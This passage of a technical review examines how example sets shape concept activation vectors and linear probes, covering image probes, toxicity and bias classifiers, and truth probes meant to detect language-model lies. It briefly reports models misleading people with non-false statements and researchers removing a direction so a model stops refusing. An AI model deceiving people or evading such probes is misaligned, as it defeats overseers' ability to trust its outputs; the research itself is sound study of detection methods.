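Nicolson and colleagues also compared two sets of negatives in a medical case, keeping the network and the positives the same. They trained a network to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, and built CAVs for features that dermatologists look for, such as regular and irregular vascular structures. The probes for these features reached accuracies of only 50 to 65% with random images as negatives, and 60 to 75% with negatives in which experts had marked the feature as absent. The second set of CAVs is better by accuracy, the usual standard, but in this set features with opposite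 meanings often had the most similar CAVs. For example, the CAV for regular vascular structures had a cosine similarity of 0.11 with the one for irregular structures, and zero or less with those for all other concepts. This pattern disappeared with random negatives.

Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the shared negatives caused this, which is plausible. Both positive groups show vascular structures and the shared negatives show none, so subtracting the negatives leaves both CAVs partly representing "vascular structures are present", whatever their shape. The TCAV scores were similar with either set of negatives. They also agreed with medical knowledge, since irregular features pushed the network towards "malignant", and an analyst could easily have taken this agreement as confirmation. Nicolson and colleagues decline to interpret the scores from either set, because one set of probes was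 inaccurate and the other apparently did not represent the concepts in its labels.

### What a low cosine similarity proves

Most of these comparisons rest on cosine similarity, which takes no account of the data. A low cosine shows that two CAVs are different vectors, but the probes may still rank images in nearly the same order. To see how, take the scores v · a and w · a that two probes v and w give to the same inputs. If Σ is the covariance of the activations, the correlation between the two sets of scores is

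(v · Σw) / √((v · Σv)(w · Σw))

This measure, called the Mahalanobis cosine similarity, is the ordinary cosine with each direction weighted by how much the activations vary along it. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated activations, one with a variance of 100 and the other with a variance of 1. The CAVs (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8, so they point in nearly opposite directions. Yet their scores have a correlation of 0.83, because almost all the variation in the scores comes from the first activation, which has the same weight in both CAVs.

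Real networks have many such nearly constant directions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compares probes that separate true from false statements in a language model, whose activations have 8,192 dimensions but vary mainly along fewer than 100. When probes trained on one kind of statement were tested on another, ordinary cosine similarity explained 56% of the variation in AUROC and the weighted version explained 98%. In some conditions, ordinary cosine similarity explained as little as 1%, while the weighted version always explained at least 95%.

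Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, prove why the fit is so close. They compare a probe with a reference probe trained on the new data, assuming equally sized classes with normally distributed scores. Let r be the gap between the class means along the first probe's direction, divided by the standard deviation within each class. The first probe's AUROC is then Φ(r/√2), where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. If the reference probe is the Fisher discriminant, the weighted cosine is proportional to r/√(1 + r²/4). Both curves are steep near zero and level off as r grows, so the relation between them is almost linear. The theory also predicts when this relation breaks down, and their experiments confirm the prediction. Training the reference probe requires labelled examples from the new data, which can also be used to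 measure the AUROC directly, but comparing the scores of two existing probes takes only unlabelled inputs.

Even with cosines near 0.08, the "chair" probe from ADE20k might rank Pascal's chairs above Pascal's other images. Checking this would require testing each probe on the other collection.

Two CAVs that rank inputs similarly can still give different TCAV scores, because conceptual sensitivity depends on the gradient and not on the covariance. In the example with two activations, a gradient of (0, 1) gives the two CAVs sensitivities of +3 and −3, and so TCAV scores of 1 and 0. A gradient of (1, 0) gives both the same sensitivity. Which case applies depends on the network. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues computed TCAV scores for "dog" across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, CAVs from different fitting methods gave strongly correlated scores that differed mostly by a small constant.

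A cosine between two CAVs should also be compared with a baseline, and random directions are a poor one because CAVs for different concepts are not random with respect to each other. In *Probing the Probes*, the cosines between ordinary CAVs for different concepts ran from −0.37 for sky and toilet to 0.54 for countertop and toilet, with an average of 0.086. That is almost exactly the average of 0.087 that Ramaswamy and colleagues found for two CAVs of the same concept. The networks and layers differ, so the match is partly a coincidence, but it gives no reason to read 0.087 as a sign of shared meaning. The average also depends on the fitting method, and was 0.206 for difference-of-means CAVs. Sampling noise of the kind that Wenkmann and Garreau measured keeps the cosine below 1 even between CAVs fitted to different samples from one collection. A cosine of 0.6 between two collections would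 therefore be poor if repeated draws from one collection gave 0.95, but very good if they gave 0.65.

### From photographs to text

The main results should also apply to language, since they depend on how a probe works and very little on the type of input. A text probe's AUROC on its own data can also depend on whatever appears alongside the concept. The warning about cosine similarity is already based partly on results from language models.

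These numbers do not carry over to text. The drop to a hard accuracy of 55% reflects how photographers frame horses and cars, and some of the spurious features in *Probing the Probes*, such as a response to the upper corners of an image, are specific to image networks. The test is also hard to repeat on text. A researcher can cut a horse out of a photograph, but an insult has no clear boundary, and rewriting the text around it may change whether it is an insult at all. Two image collections are usually labeled with largely the same definition of a chair, but two collections of toxic comments may be labeled with different definitions of toxicity. If their CAVs differ, the cause may be the accompanying features, as with the photographs, or the two sets may represent different concepts.

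## Toxicity and bias in text classifiers and language models

Two people collecting toxic comments for a probe may choose different kinds of examples, because "toxic" can mean that a comment contains swearing, insults, threats, attacks on a group, or contempt implied without a single harsh word. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) notes that very few computer science papers on hate speech state which definition they use.

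### What counts as toxic

The comments below are mild, and each fits one reading better than the others. The last comes from a sentiment study discussed later in this section.

| Reading of "toxic" | Positive example | What such examples often share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Profanity | "Holy crap, what a goal!" | A short list of vulgar words |
| Insult | "You are an idiot." | The word "you" and a few nouns |
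| Threat | "I know where you live." | "I" and "you" in one sentence |
| Identity attack | "Foreigners are lazy." | Names of groups |
| Implied contempt | "You are so smart for a woman." | Few harsh words, sometimes a compliment |

An analyst who takes toxicity to mean profanity would put the football comment among the positive examples and the backhanded compliment among the negative ones, while one who takes it to mean contempt for groups would do the reverse.

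Published datasets also define toxicity differently. The MuTox dataset's guidelines, reprinted in *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024), count profanity as toxic, along with hate speech, pornographic language and bullying. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) limits toxicity to hate speech, abusive language and sexual harassment. A widely used definition, quoted in *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025), covers rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments that may drive people out of a discussion, so whether a comment is toxic depends partly on how readers react.

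*AustroTox* (2024), a dataset of Austrian German comments, labels vulgar words separately from offensiveness, because a vulgar comment can be harmless. An analyst building a CAV for offensiveness can use these labels to include vulgar but harmless comments among the negatives. The CAV then captures less profanity, as it did when friendly swearing was added to the negatives in the earlier hostility example.

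Datasets with similar labels can contain different mixtures of implicit and explicit examples. According to *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025), 87% of the hate speech in the IHC dataset is implicit, compared with 35% of the toxic comments in JigsawToxic. A random sample of 50 positive examples would therefore include about 43 implicit ones if drawn from IHC, but about 18 if drawn from JigsawToxic.

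### Swapping the examples of anti-Asian abuse

Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2022) came closest to a direct test on text in *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors*. They examined whether abuse classifiers trained on data from before the COVID-19 pandemic would recognise the anti-Asian abuse that came with it. The classifiers were versions of RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT. One was trained on about 44,000 Wikipedia comments and another, for comparison, on pandemic tweets from the East-Asian Prejudice dataset.

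The researchers sorted abusive tweets into explicit and implicit ones. Explicit tweets contain profanity, insults or rudeness that a reader can recognise without knowing about the pandemic. Implicit tweets, such as "it is not covid 19 but wuhanvirus", lack such language. To see whether the source matters, they took implicit tweets from both East-Asian Prejudice and a second dataset, COVID-HATE. They chose 100 tweets by hand for each concept, made 1,000 CAVs by averaging the activations of five tweets at a time, and computed TCAV scores on 2,000 random tweets.

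| Concept examples | Mean TCAV score, Wikipedia classifier | Mean TCAV score, East-Asian Prejudice classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random tweets | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Explicit anti-Asian abuse | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Implicit, from East-Asian Prejudice | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| Implicit, from COVID-HATE | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| General hate from before the pandemic | 0.75 | 0.00 |

An analyst who asks whether the Wikipedia classifier treats anti-Asian abuse as toxic could therefore get a score of 0.96 or 0.00, depending on which tweets they use as examples. Much of this gap probably reflects a real difference in how the classifier handles explicit and implicit abuse. Its AUROC was 0.74 on COVID-HATE, where 85% of the abuse is explicit, and 0.64 on East-Asian Prejudice, where only 8% is. Both scores may be right for their own examples, but it would be a mistake to report either one as the score for "anti-Asian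 abuse" in general.

The difference between the two implicit sets is harder to explain, since the researchers sorted both by the same rule. The 0.32 for COVID-HATE is an average of very unequal scores. Their standard deviation is 0.44, close to the maximum of 0.47 for scores between 0 and 1 with this mean, so most of the CAVs must have scored close to 0 or close to 1. About a third of the draws made the classifier look very sensitive to implicit abuse, and the rest made it look insensitive. Oddly, the paper does not mark 0.32 as significantly different from the score for random tweets, although an ordinary t-test on 1,000 such scores would find a clear difference. That test would overstate the certainty, though, because all the CAVs reuse the same 100 tweets.

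Nejadgholi and colleagues averaged only positive examples because classifier-based CAVs had failed them. With a linear classifier, the results depended so much on which random tweets served as negatives that the researchers could not reproduce them. But averaging the positives changes what a score of zero means. Write the CAV as r + d, where r is the mean activation of random tweets and d is whatever the concept tweets add. The sensitivity is then

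∇h · r + ∇h · d

Random tweets score 0.00 in the table, so the first term must be negative for nearly every input. A concept scores above zero only if the effect of d outweighs that of r. Implicit abuse, which scores 0.00, could therefore still be weakly associated with toxicity. Subtracting r, which gives the usual difference of means, would show whether it is.

The same study used this dependence on examples to choose training data. The researchers averaged each new tweet with two explicit tweets, repeated this with many explicit pairs, and recorded the mean TCAV score. The score stayed close to 1 when the new tweet was explicit and tended to fall when it was implicit. They then added the 3,000 training tweets with the lowest scores to the Wikipedia classifier's training data, and its AUROC on East-Asian Prejudice rose from 0.64 to 0.81. When they instead selected tweets on which the classifier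 had low confidence, the best AUROC was 0.69, with 4,000 tweets. The drop in score after changing a single example therefore helped show what the classifier had not yet learned.

### Sentiment and identity groups

Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (*Towards Procedural Fairness*, 2022) avoided most of the confounds in real tweets by writing their examples from a template. They examined a RoBERTa classifier trained on more than 1.8 million comments from Civil Comments using a method meant to reduce bias against identity groups. They took a lexicon of words that people had rated from negative to positive, selected 100 adjectives at each of five levels, and inserted each one into the sentence "They are ___."

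The TCAV score for the label "toxicity" was 0.87 with very negative adjectives, 0.47 with negative ones, and 0 with the others. These scores were consistent with the classifier's behaviour, as adding the very negative sentences to random tweets raised the predicted probability of toxicity by 0.22 on average, while adding neutral or positive ones changed it by at most 0.01.

The researchers then replaced "They" with the names of groups and kept the adjectives. These are some of the scores for "toxicity":

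| Subject of the sentence | Very negative | Neutral | Very positive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| These people | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Women | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Muslims | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| Black people | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Gay people | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Disabled people | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Nejadgholi and colleagues conclude that the classifier relies too much on the names of some groups and reacts too little to negative remarks about disabled people. The evidence is good because the sentences differ only in their subject. The results also show how a careless example set could mislead. An analyst who defined "very positive sentiment" with sentences about gay people would get a score of 0.93 and conclude that praise makes a comment toxic. But every sentence in that set names the group, and there are no negative examples to cancel the effect of the name.

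The researchers also conclude that even strong praise cannot cancel the effect of the group's name. This is less certain, because the TCAV score counts how many inputs a concept makes more toxic in the classifier's rating and ignores the size of each increase. "Black people are wonderful" could raise the toxicity score far less than a neutral sentence about Black people and still raise it for 92% of inputs. Subtracting the neutral sentences about the same group would isolate the effect of praise. The researchers acknowledge that all the results rest on one grammatical pattern.

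They also tested a mixture of the very negative and very positive sentences. The toxicity score fell to 0.01, although adding the mixed sentences to tweets still raised the predicted probability by 0.11. They interpret the low score as a sign that the mixture is not a coherent concept. A simpler explanation, suggested by the CAV formula, is that mixing in sentences with little effect on toxicity shrinks the effect of d, which may then no longer outweigh r.

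### Negative emotion in three classifiers

A remark such as "they are disgusting" is often abusive, but a classifier should not flag every comment that contains it. In *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*, Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023) tested for this error in three RoBERTa classifiers, named Jigsaw, Civil Comments and TweetEval after their training data. Their concept examples combined seven protected groups with just under 400 words for disgust and anger, and this time they fitted linear classifiers to separate these examples from random tweets.

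The usual TCAV score did little to distinguish the concept from random tweets. It was 1.00 for Jigsaw and TweetEval and 0.67 for Civil Comments, but CAVs for random tweets also averaged 0.5 to 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The researchers therefore added a measure of the size of the sensitivities, calculated as the sum of the positive ones divided by the number of inputs. It was 0.15 for TweetEval, 0.05 for Civil Comments and 0.04 for Jigsaw.

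They checked this against 280 test sentences, half of which call a group disgusting or vile and half of which object to such remarks. TweetEval's accuracy averaged 50% across all decision thresholds, no better than guessing, while the other two classifiers averaged about 60%. The check is not fully independent, because the hateful sentences follow nearly the same pattern as the concept examples.

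The researchers also replaced the protected groups with "They" and tested four emotions separately. TweetEval again had the highest values, from 0.11 for sadness to 0.20 for disgust, so the finding that it relies most on negative emotion holds for both kinds of examples. Jigsaw scored slightly below Civil Comments with the protected groups, but above it with "They" and words for disgust, at 0.08 against 0.05, so the order of these two depends on the examples. Nejadgholi and colleagues advise against treating these values as absolute scores.

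### Toxicity directions in large language models

RoBERTa classifiers are small and specialised. No published study appears to have fitted toxicity CAVs to example sets based on different definitions in the same layer of a large general-purpose language model and compared the results. For such models, the claim that the definition of toxicity changes the CAV's direction therefore rests on theory, results from classifiers, and indirect evidence.

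Some of that evidence comes from work on making models less toxic. *DAPI* (2025) trains a separate probe for each category of toxicity, which makes sense only if the categories have different directions. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) finds that the words closest to the toxic directions in the middle layers of GPT-2, an older language model, are mostly swear words. Such a direction might miss polite contempt, although this result doesn't show whether it does.

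*From Directions to Cones* (2025) reports a failed attempt to find a direction for toxicity. The researchers computed a difference of means from ToxiGen, a dataset of toxic and benign phrases about minority groups. When they removed this direction from the model's activations, the model stopped refusing outright but still would not write toxic text, so they concluded that they had not found a valid direction for toxicity. The failure may be due to the examples or to the model's training to refuse.

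Comparing directions from different papers would not fill the gap, because the directions often come from different layers. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) found that, even within the same model, toxicity directions from most pairs of layers had a cosine similarity below 0.5.

Labels taken from a classifier can also pass its mistakes on to a probe. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) trains probes on a language model's responses, using labels from a RoBERTa classifier in the Detoxify collection, which also includes the classifier in the sentiment study. If the labelling classifier also reacts to the names of groups, harmless responses that mention those groups become positive examples, and a probe can achieve high accuracy by repeating the error.

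### Bias as a relation between concepts

Gender is relatively easy to illustrate with a pair of sentences, such as "She opened the door" and "The door opened", because only the first mentions a woman. A model's bias can't be illustrated this way, because a sentence like "She is a nurse" is ordinary, and a model is biased only if it connects nursing with women more strongly than it should. A CAV trained on prejudiced statements would represent expressed prejudice, which an unbiased model should also be able to recognise. Bias is a relation between a group and a judgement, so researchers need examples of both, and each set can contain its own confounds.

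Older work on word embeddings, which assign every word a fixed vector, shows how much the examples for the group can matter. Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, kept one embedding fixed and measured the gender bias of 320 professions with ten different word pairs. One of their measures is

w · (x − y) / ‖x − y‖

where w is the vector for the profession and x and y are a pair such as "she" and "he". This is a difference-of-means CAV with one positive and one negative example. It classed "surgeon" as male with "she" and "he", but as female with "woman" and "man". Only about a quarter of the professions kept the same direction of bias with all ten pairs. This is a true swap with the model held fixed, but an extreme one, because a direction based on two words has no averaging to reduce the noise.

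Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets*, apply the idea to large language models with a method called BiasLens. To test whether a model links doctors with men, they proceed as follows:

1. The language model GPT-4o writes 150 short sentences about each of the concepts "doctor", "male" and "female". Its prompts vary the aspect, tone and format, and ask it to avoid stereotypes. The negatives are 150 short passages from a collection of web pages.
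2. A logistic regression at each layer gives a CAV for each concept.
3. The researchers give the model a short prompt, such as "Identified as", and push its activations along the CAV until the probe is 99.9% confident that the concept is present.
4. A sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a long list of mostly inactive features, processes the final activations before and after the push. The difference between the two normalised lists is the concept's vector.
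5. The bias score is the absolute difference between two cosine similarities, that of "doctor" with "male" and that of "doctor" with "female".

If those similarities were 0.5 and 0.4, the score would be 0.1. The score is an absolute value, so it does not show which group the model favours.

Gao and colleagues compared the scores with six existing measures in three models. The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare rankings and run from −1 to 1.

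| Existing measure | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference in classification quality (F1) | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Equal opportunity difference | 0.14 | 0.89 | −0.94 |
| Individual fairness | 0.43 | 0.77 | −0.71 |
| Group fairness | 0.26 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Similarity of sentence vectors (SEAT) | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| Likelihood of text after gendered prompts | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.15 |

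The agreement is much less consistent than the paper's summary implies by citing correlations above 0.85. Each correlation in the first four rows is based on only six concepts, so it has to reach about 0.89 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. Five of the twelve correlations in these rows do, and one of those is negative. The paper's text also gives some values that differ from the table's, such as 0.43 instead of 0.14 for equal opportunity in Gemma 2 2B. The first four rows test whether topics in reviews, such as food or acting, lean towards positive or negative sentiment, so they do not concern social groups. In the last two rows, which concern gender and occupations, BiasLens agrees best with SEAT, which also compares vectors inside the model. It agrees only weakly with the likelihood test, which is closer to the model's behaviour.

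The probes' average accuracy of more than 99% does not prove the paper's claim that the method is robust to the choice of concept texts, because short sentences by GPT-4o may differ from web text in many ways besides the concept. If the sentences for "female" mention family more often than those for "male", the comparison with "doctor" will partly measure an association with family. A better test would be to generate a second set of sentences and recompute the bias scores. The researchers also used different prompts for each model, such as "Identified as" for one and "Commonly seen as" for another, so a difference between two models' gender scores could come from the prompts.

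### Sensitive attributes across datasets

In *Evaluating Concept Discovery Methods for Sensitive Attributes in Language Models* (2025), Schröder, Schulz and Hammer tested how well probes for attributes such as gender, religion and ethnicity carry over between datasets. They trained CAVs on the embeddings of several language models and scored them with F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases found. A perfect score is 1. On a dataset of biographies, F1 for the gender CAVs fell from 0.91 to 0.45 when the CAVs came from other datasets. On Jigsaw comments, the mean F1 over several attributes fell from 0.38 to 0.23.

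Part of this drop may come from the threshold that separates yes from no, since F1 depends on it. But the labels also mean different things. Gender labels in the biographies are based on pronouns, while Jigsaw's labels mark any mention of a group. F1 was lowest, at 0.08, when CAVs for mentions of race were used to recognise tweets written in African American English. Schröder and colleagues attribute this to the change from mentioning a group to writing in a dialect.

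In *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models* (2026), Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer tested whether linear probes are the wrong tool for such attributes. They compared linear probes with small neural networks on eight datasets and many language models. The linear probes were only negligibly better overall, and the choice of dataset affected performance much more. The measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect probe and close to the share of positive examples for random guessing. Linear probes scored at least 0.97 on the biographies with every family of models, but between 0.08 and 0.31 on SBIC, a hate-speech dataset. This measure tends to be lower for rare groups, though the researchers found no clear link between a group's frequency and its score.

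Whether a non-linear probe helped also depended on the training texts. For models selected because the neural network had seemed promising, training on Jigsaw gave it an average advantage over the linear probe of 0.12 on Jigsaw and 0.04 to 0.07 on the other datasets. After training on SBIC, it usually did worse than the linear probe, by as much as 0.14. Schröder and colleagues suspect that inconsistent or very specific labels in SBIC are the cause, and point out that Jigsaw is 10 to 20 times as large. The datasets also define positive examples differently, since Jigsaw labels every mention of a group, while SBIC labels a group only if the comment targets it with hate. "My Muslim neighbour fixed my bike" would be a positive example of "Muslim" in Jigsaw and a negative one in SBIC. Labelling the same comments under both rules would separate the effect of the definition from that of the texts.

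## Truth probes tested on statements unlike their training examples

Truth is a convenient concept for studying example sets because people rarely dispute simple facts, such as that Paris is in France, whereas they often disagree about which comments are toxic. A researcher can therefore change the topic, wording or logical form of the statements without changing what the label means. Much of this work aims to build a lie detector, a probe that flags a language model's false outputs. Such a detector would have to work on statements unlike its training examples. Even then, it would miss some deception, because models can also mislead people with statements that are not false. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found this in some of the models it tested.

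### How to read a transfer test

A transfer test trains a probe on one kind of true and false statement and scores it on another. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.98 on statements about cities and 0.60 on arithmetic. The usual conclusion is that it learned something narrower than truth, such as whether a city and a country belong together. That is often correct, but a drop can have other causes:

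- The new statements may shift all the probe's scores past its threshold, as may have happened with the objects pasted onto new backgrounds. This lowers accuracy but leaves AUROC unchanged.
- The model may not know or compute whether the new statements are true. A probe trained directly on them gives a rough ceiling, and if that probe also fails, the poor transfer says little about the original examples.
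- The label may have changed its meaning, for instance from "false" to "not what the user asked for".

Even if the probe did learn something narrow, its drop in performance doesn't show that the model lacks a general truth direction. Many directions can separate the same training examples, so the model may have a general one that the fitting procedure missed.

An AUROC near 0 is more informative than one near 0.5. The probe still separates the new true and false statements almost perfectly but ranks the false ones higher, so it must be tracking a feature whose relation to truth has reversed. A probe that transfers well may also be tracking something other than truth, such as a confound shared by the training and test statements. For example, true sentences are often more probable as text than false ones.

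### From new topics to negated statements

For *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) compiled 6,084 statements on six topics. For five topics, they used tables of facts, such as the atomic numbers of the elements, and made false statements by swapping in a value from another row. For the sixth, ChatGPT supplied scientific facts and their opposites, which two people checked. They trained a classifier, a small neural network rather than a linear probe, on all but one topic and tested it on the one left out. On activations from Meta's Llama 2 7B, its accuracy at the best layer averaged 83%, ranging from 69% for elements to 92% for cities. A classifier trained on BERT's representations of the same sentences averaged 54%.

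Azaria and Mitchell suspect that the models' training data covered elements and animals less than cities, in which case the low scores reflect information the models lacked. In their tests on one layer of OPT-6.7b, an older model, accuracy averaged 71% across the held-out topics but only 60% on sentences the model had generated. Choosing a new threshold raised the 60% to 66%, so the original threshold accounted for roughly half of the loss.

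A new topic is a fairly mild test, because nearly all the statements are still affirmative. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) rebuilt the classifier for the larger LLaMA 30B and tested it on negations, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives accuracies at layer 56 of 60. Guessing would give about 50%.

| Topic | Affirmative statements | Negations, after training on affirmative statements from other topics | Negations, after training on all affirmative statements and the other topic's negations |
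| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scientific facts | 82% | 37% | 57% |
| Companies | 77% | 46% | 63% |

The classifier may have learned whether the parts of a sentence belong together, which would explain why its accuracy fell below 50%. "Earth", "orbits" and "sun" belong together, so it would label both the affirmative sentence and its negation true, even though the negation is false. Most false statements in the training data came from mismatched table rows, so the training labels could not separate truth from whether the parts belong together.

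Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the original classifiers probably did not find a representation of truth, and the results support this. But the last column is weaker evidence that negated training examples don't help, because only about 3% of the training set for the test on scientific facts was negated (550 negations added to about 16,000 affirmative statements). The researchers expect that more negations would give better probes.

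### Why the same probe can fail at one layer and work at another

Marks and Tegmark, in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), built sets of simple statements from fixed templates. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), which reuses several of these sets, lists 1,496 statements of the form "The city of [city] is in [country]", 354 Spanish–English translations, 1,980 number comparisons, and negated versions of the first two sets. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi report in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) that Marks and Tegmark chose activations that influenced the model's output and found that truth directions transferred across topics and sentence structures.

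Negated statements also help to separate truth from likelihood. In a comment on *How well do truth probes generalise?*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, one of the two researchers reports that truth correlated with the text's probability at −0.63 for negated city statements and −0.89 for negated translations. A probe that only tracked likelihood would do badly on these statements, yet truth probes for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 often transferred well.

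This seems to contradict Levinstein and Herrmann. *Truth is Universal* (2024) offers a way to reconcile such results with two directions. One, G, separates true from false statements in general. The other, P, separates them in affirmative statements and reverses in negated ones. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The part of the activations that depends on truth is then

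tG + tpP

Among affirmative statements, the difference between the true and false means is 2(G + P). Among negated ones it is 2(G − P). If we train a difference-of-means probe on affirmative statements and apply it to negated ones, the average score of the true statements exceeds that of the false ones by

2(G + P) · 2(G − P) = 4(‖G‖² − ‖P‖²)

The probe therefore transfers if G is longer than P, and reverses if P is longer. If half of the training statements are negated, P cancels and the probe points along G. With only 3% negated, the direction is about G + 0.94P. This is only a rough guide to Levinstein and Herrmann's result, because their classifier was not linear. *Truth is Universal* reports that a classifier using both directions reached 94% accuracy on simple statements and 95% on more complex lies.

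Poulis and colleagues measured both directions across the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 7, P explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and G about 10%. Probes trained on affirmative city statements at layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0 on the negations. At layer 12, which *Truth is Universal* examined, G and P each explained about a third. In the middle layers, G explained more than P, and the probes transferred well. The formula predicts this order, although the probes were logistic regressions. The examples were the same at every layer, so a failed transfer at one layer does not show that they are too narrow for the model as a whole.

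Probes failed on harder statements even at layer 25. A probe trained on claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so a lack of information in the model does not explain the drop. Poulis and colleagues suggest that the model can solve the two-city version by comparing two facts, without counting. They also acknowledge that the harder statements are longer, so length may contribute.

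The text around a statement also affects the direction a probe finds. When Poulis and colleagues placed "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, the probes for simple facts became almost perpendicular to those trained without these words. The added text also improved some transfers. For example, probes trained on two-step arithmetic transferred weakly to simple facts without a question, but had a mean AUROC of 0.96 across several question formats. Separate truth directions for arithmetic and geography may therefore be an effect of the prompt.

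### More kinds of statements or more statements

*How well do truth probes generalise?* (2024) tested transfer across 18 datasets from three papers. It built about 1,500 probes by combining these datasets with eight ways of finding a direction and ten layers of Llama 2 13B. The datasets included questions about the topic of an article or the sentiment of a review, with correct answers labelled "true". The main measure was recovered accuracy, which is a probe's accuracy on a new dataset divided by that of the best probe trained on that dataset. From layer 13 onwards, 36% of the probes had a recovered accuracy above 80%. The best probe, a difference of means trained on a topic-classification dataset, averaged 92.8%.

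These figures may be less impressive than they sound. If the best probe for a two-choice dataset is right 62.5% of the time, guessing recovers 80% of that accuracy. When a reader asked about the accuracies used as ceilings, the post's author considered them sensible but did not include them. Still, the measure mostly avoids threshold errors, because it usually compares the scores of correct and incorrect answers to the same question.

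The datasets also clustered by the paper they came from. Each paper used its own prompt style, and the post suggests that some probes may have overfitted to the token at which the answer becomes clear. The Fisher discriminant did better than other probes on the dataset it was trained on but worse on new ones. This fits the earlier point that it favours any confound that separates the training groups well.

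In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) varied the number of training datasets. They first trained a logistic regression on correct and incorrect answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to invite common misconceptions. It reached 82% accuracy on new TruthfulQA examples. They then compared several training sets on the same eight test datasets, which covered short-answer questions, summaries and sentence completion. The model was the chat version of Llama 2 7B.

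| Training examples | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TruthfulQA alone | 54.4% | 50.7% |
| 41 datasets from other tasks | 69.2% | 70.5% |
| Those 41, plus other datasets from the test task | 71.4% | 69.5% |
| All datasets, including examples from the test datasets | 79.1% | 71.6% |

Accuracy on the test tasks generally rose as the researchers added training tasks. But ten examples from each of the 41 datasets (about 400 in total) worked about as well as 800 from each (some 30,000). This fits the theory of CAVs, in which more examples of the same kind only reduce noise. Examples from a new dataset can also weaken features peculiar to the old ones.

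Training on examples from the test datasets barely improved the difference-of-means probe, so it lost little when applied to datasets it wasn't trained on. Logistic regression improved by almost ten points with such examples, perhaps because it learned features specific to each dataset.

Liu and colleagues take these results as support for a universal truth direction, but two features of the design weaken the case. Their probes use a fixed threshold of zero, so the probe that scored 50.7% in the first row could still be useful for ranking correct answers above wrong ones. GPT-4 also wrote the wrong answers for many of the datasets that lacked them. If people wrote the correct answers and GPT-4 wrote the wrong ones in both the training and test tasks, a probe can transfer by detecting differences between human and GPT-4 writing. Testing the same probes on wrong answers from another source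 would show how much this matters.

### When the intended examples have no labels

Labels at least specify which distinction the fitting procedure should find. For tasks that people cannot judge reliably, researchers have tried methods that need no labels or use only labels from easier tasks. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested whether such methods find correctness when there is another feature they could find instead.

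The probing methods in their study start from contrast pairs. The researchers write a claim such as "Response 1 is more correct than Response 2", append "True" to one copy and "False" to the other, and record the activations for both. Principal component analysis takes the direction along which the differences within pairs vary most. Contrast-consistent search looks for a direction that gives the two copies confident and opposite scores. Neither method selects for correctness specifically. Suppose that correctness shifts the difference by 2 in either direction and a professor's endorsement shifts it by 3, independently of correctness. The endorsement then contributes a variance of 9 and correctness contributes 4, so principal component analysis finds the endorsement.

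Canavan and colleagues used GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem. They chose one of the two at random and altered it, so the alteration was unrelated to correctness. In one version, they added that a professor had given the solution's answer. In two others, they changed the solution's punctuation or grammatical tense. In Llama 3.1 8B, the professor's opinion reduced the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy with altered punctuation, and within 2 with altered tense.

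Two other datasets already contained competing features. LIAR contains political statements labeled for factual correctness and political leaning, which are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was correct, the predictions of every method except ensembles that combined many principal components agreed more closely with political leaning than with correctness. On Civil Comments, a prompt about sexual explicitness produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as they matched explicitness, or better, except with a prompting method in which the model repeatedly relabels its own examples.

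Canavan and colleagues suggest that the methods find whichever feature is most salient to the model. The GSM8K results are the strongest evidence for this, because the same problems without the added feature provide a baseline. The LIAR results may instead arise because the model does not know whether many of the statements are correct. The salience explanation is also partly circular, because they infer salience from the methods' behaviour and do not measure it separately.

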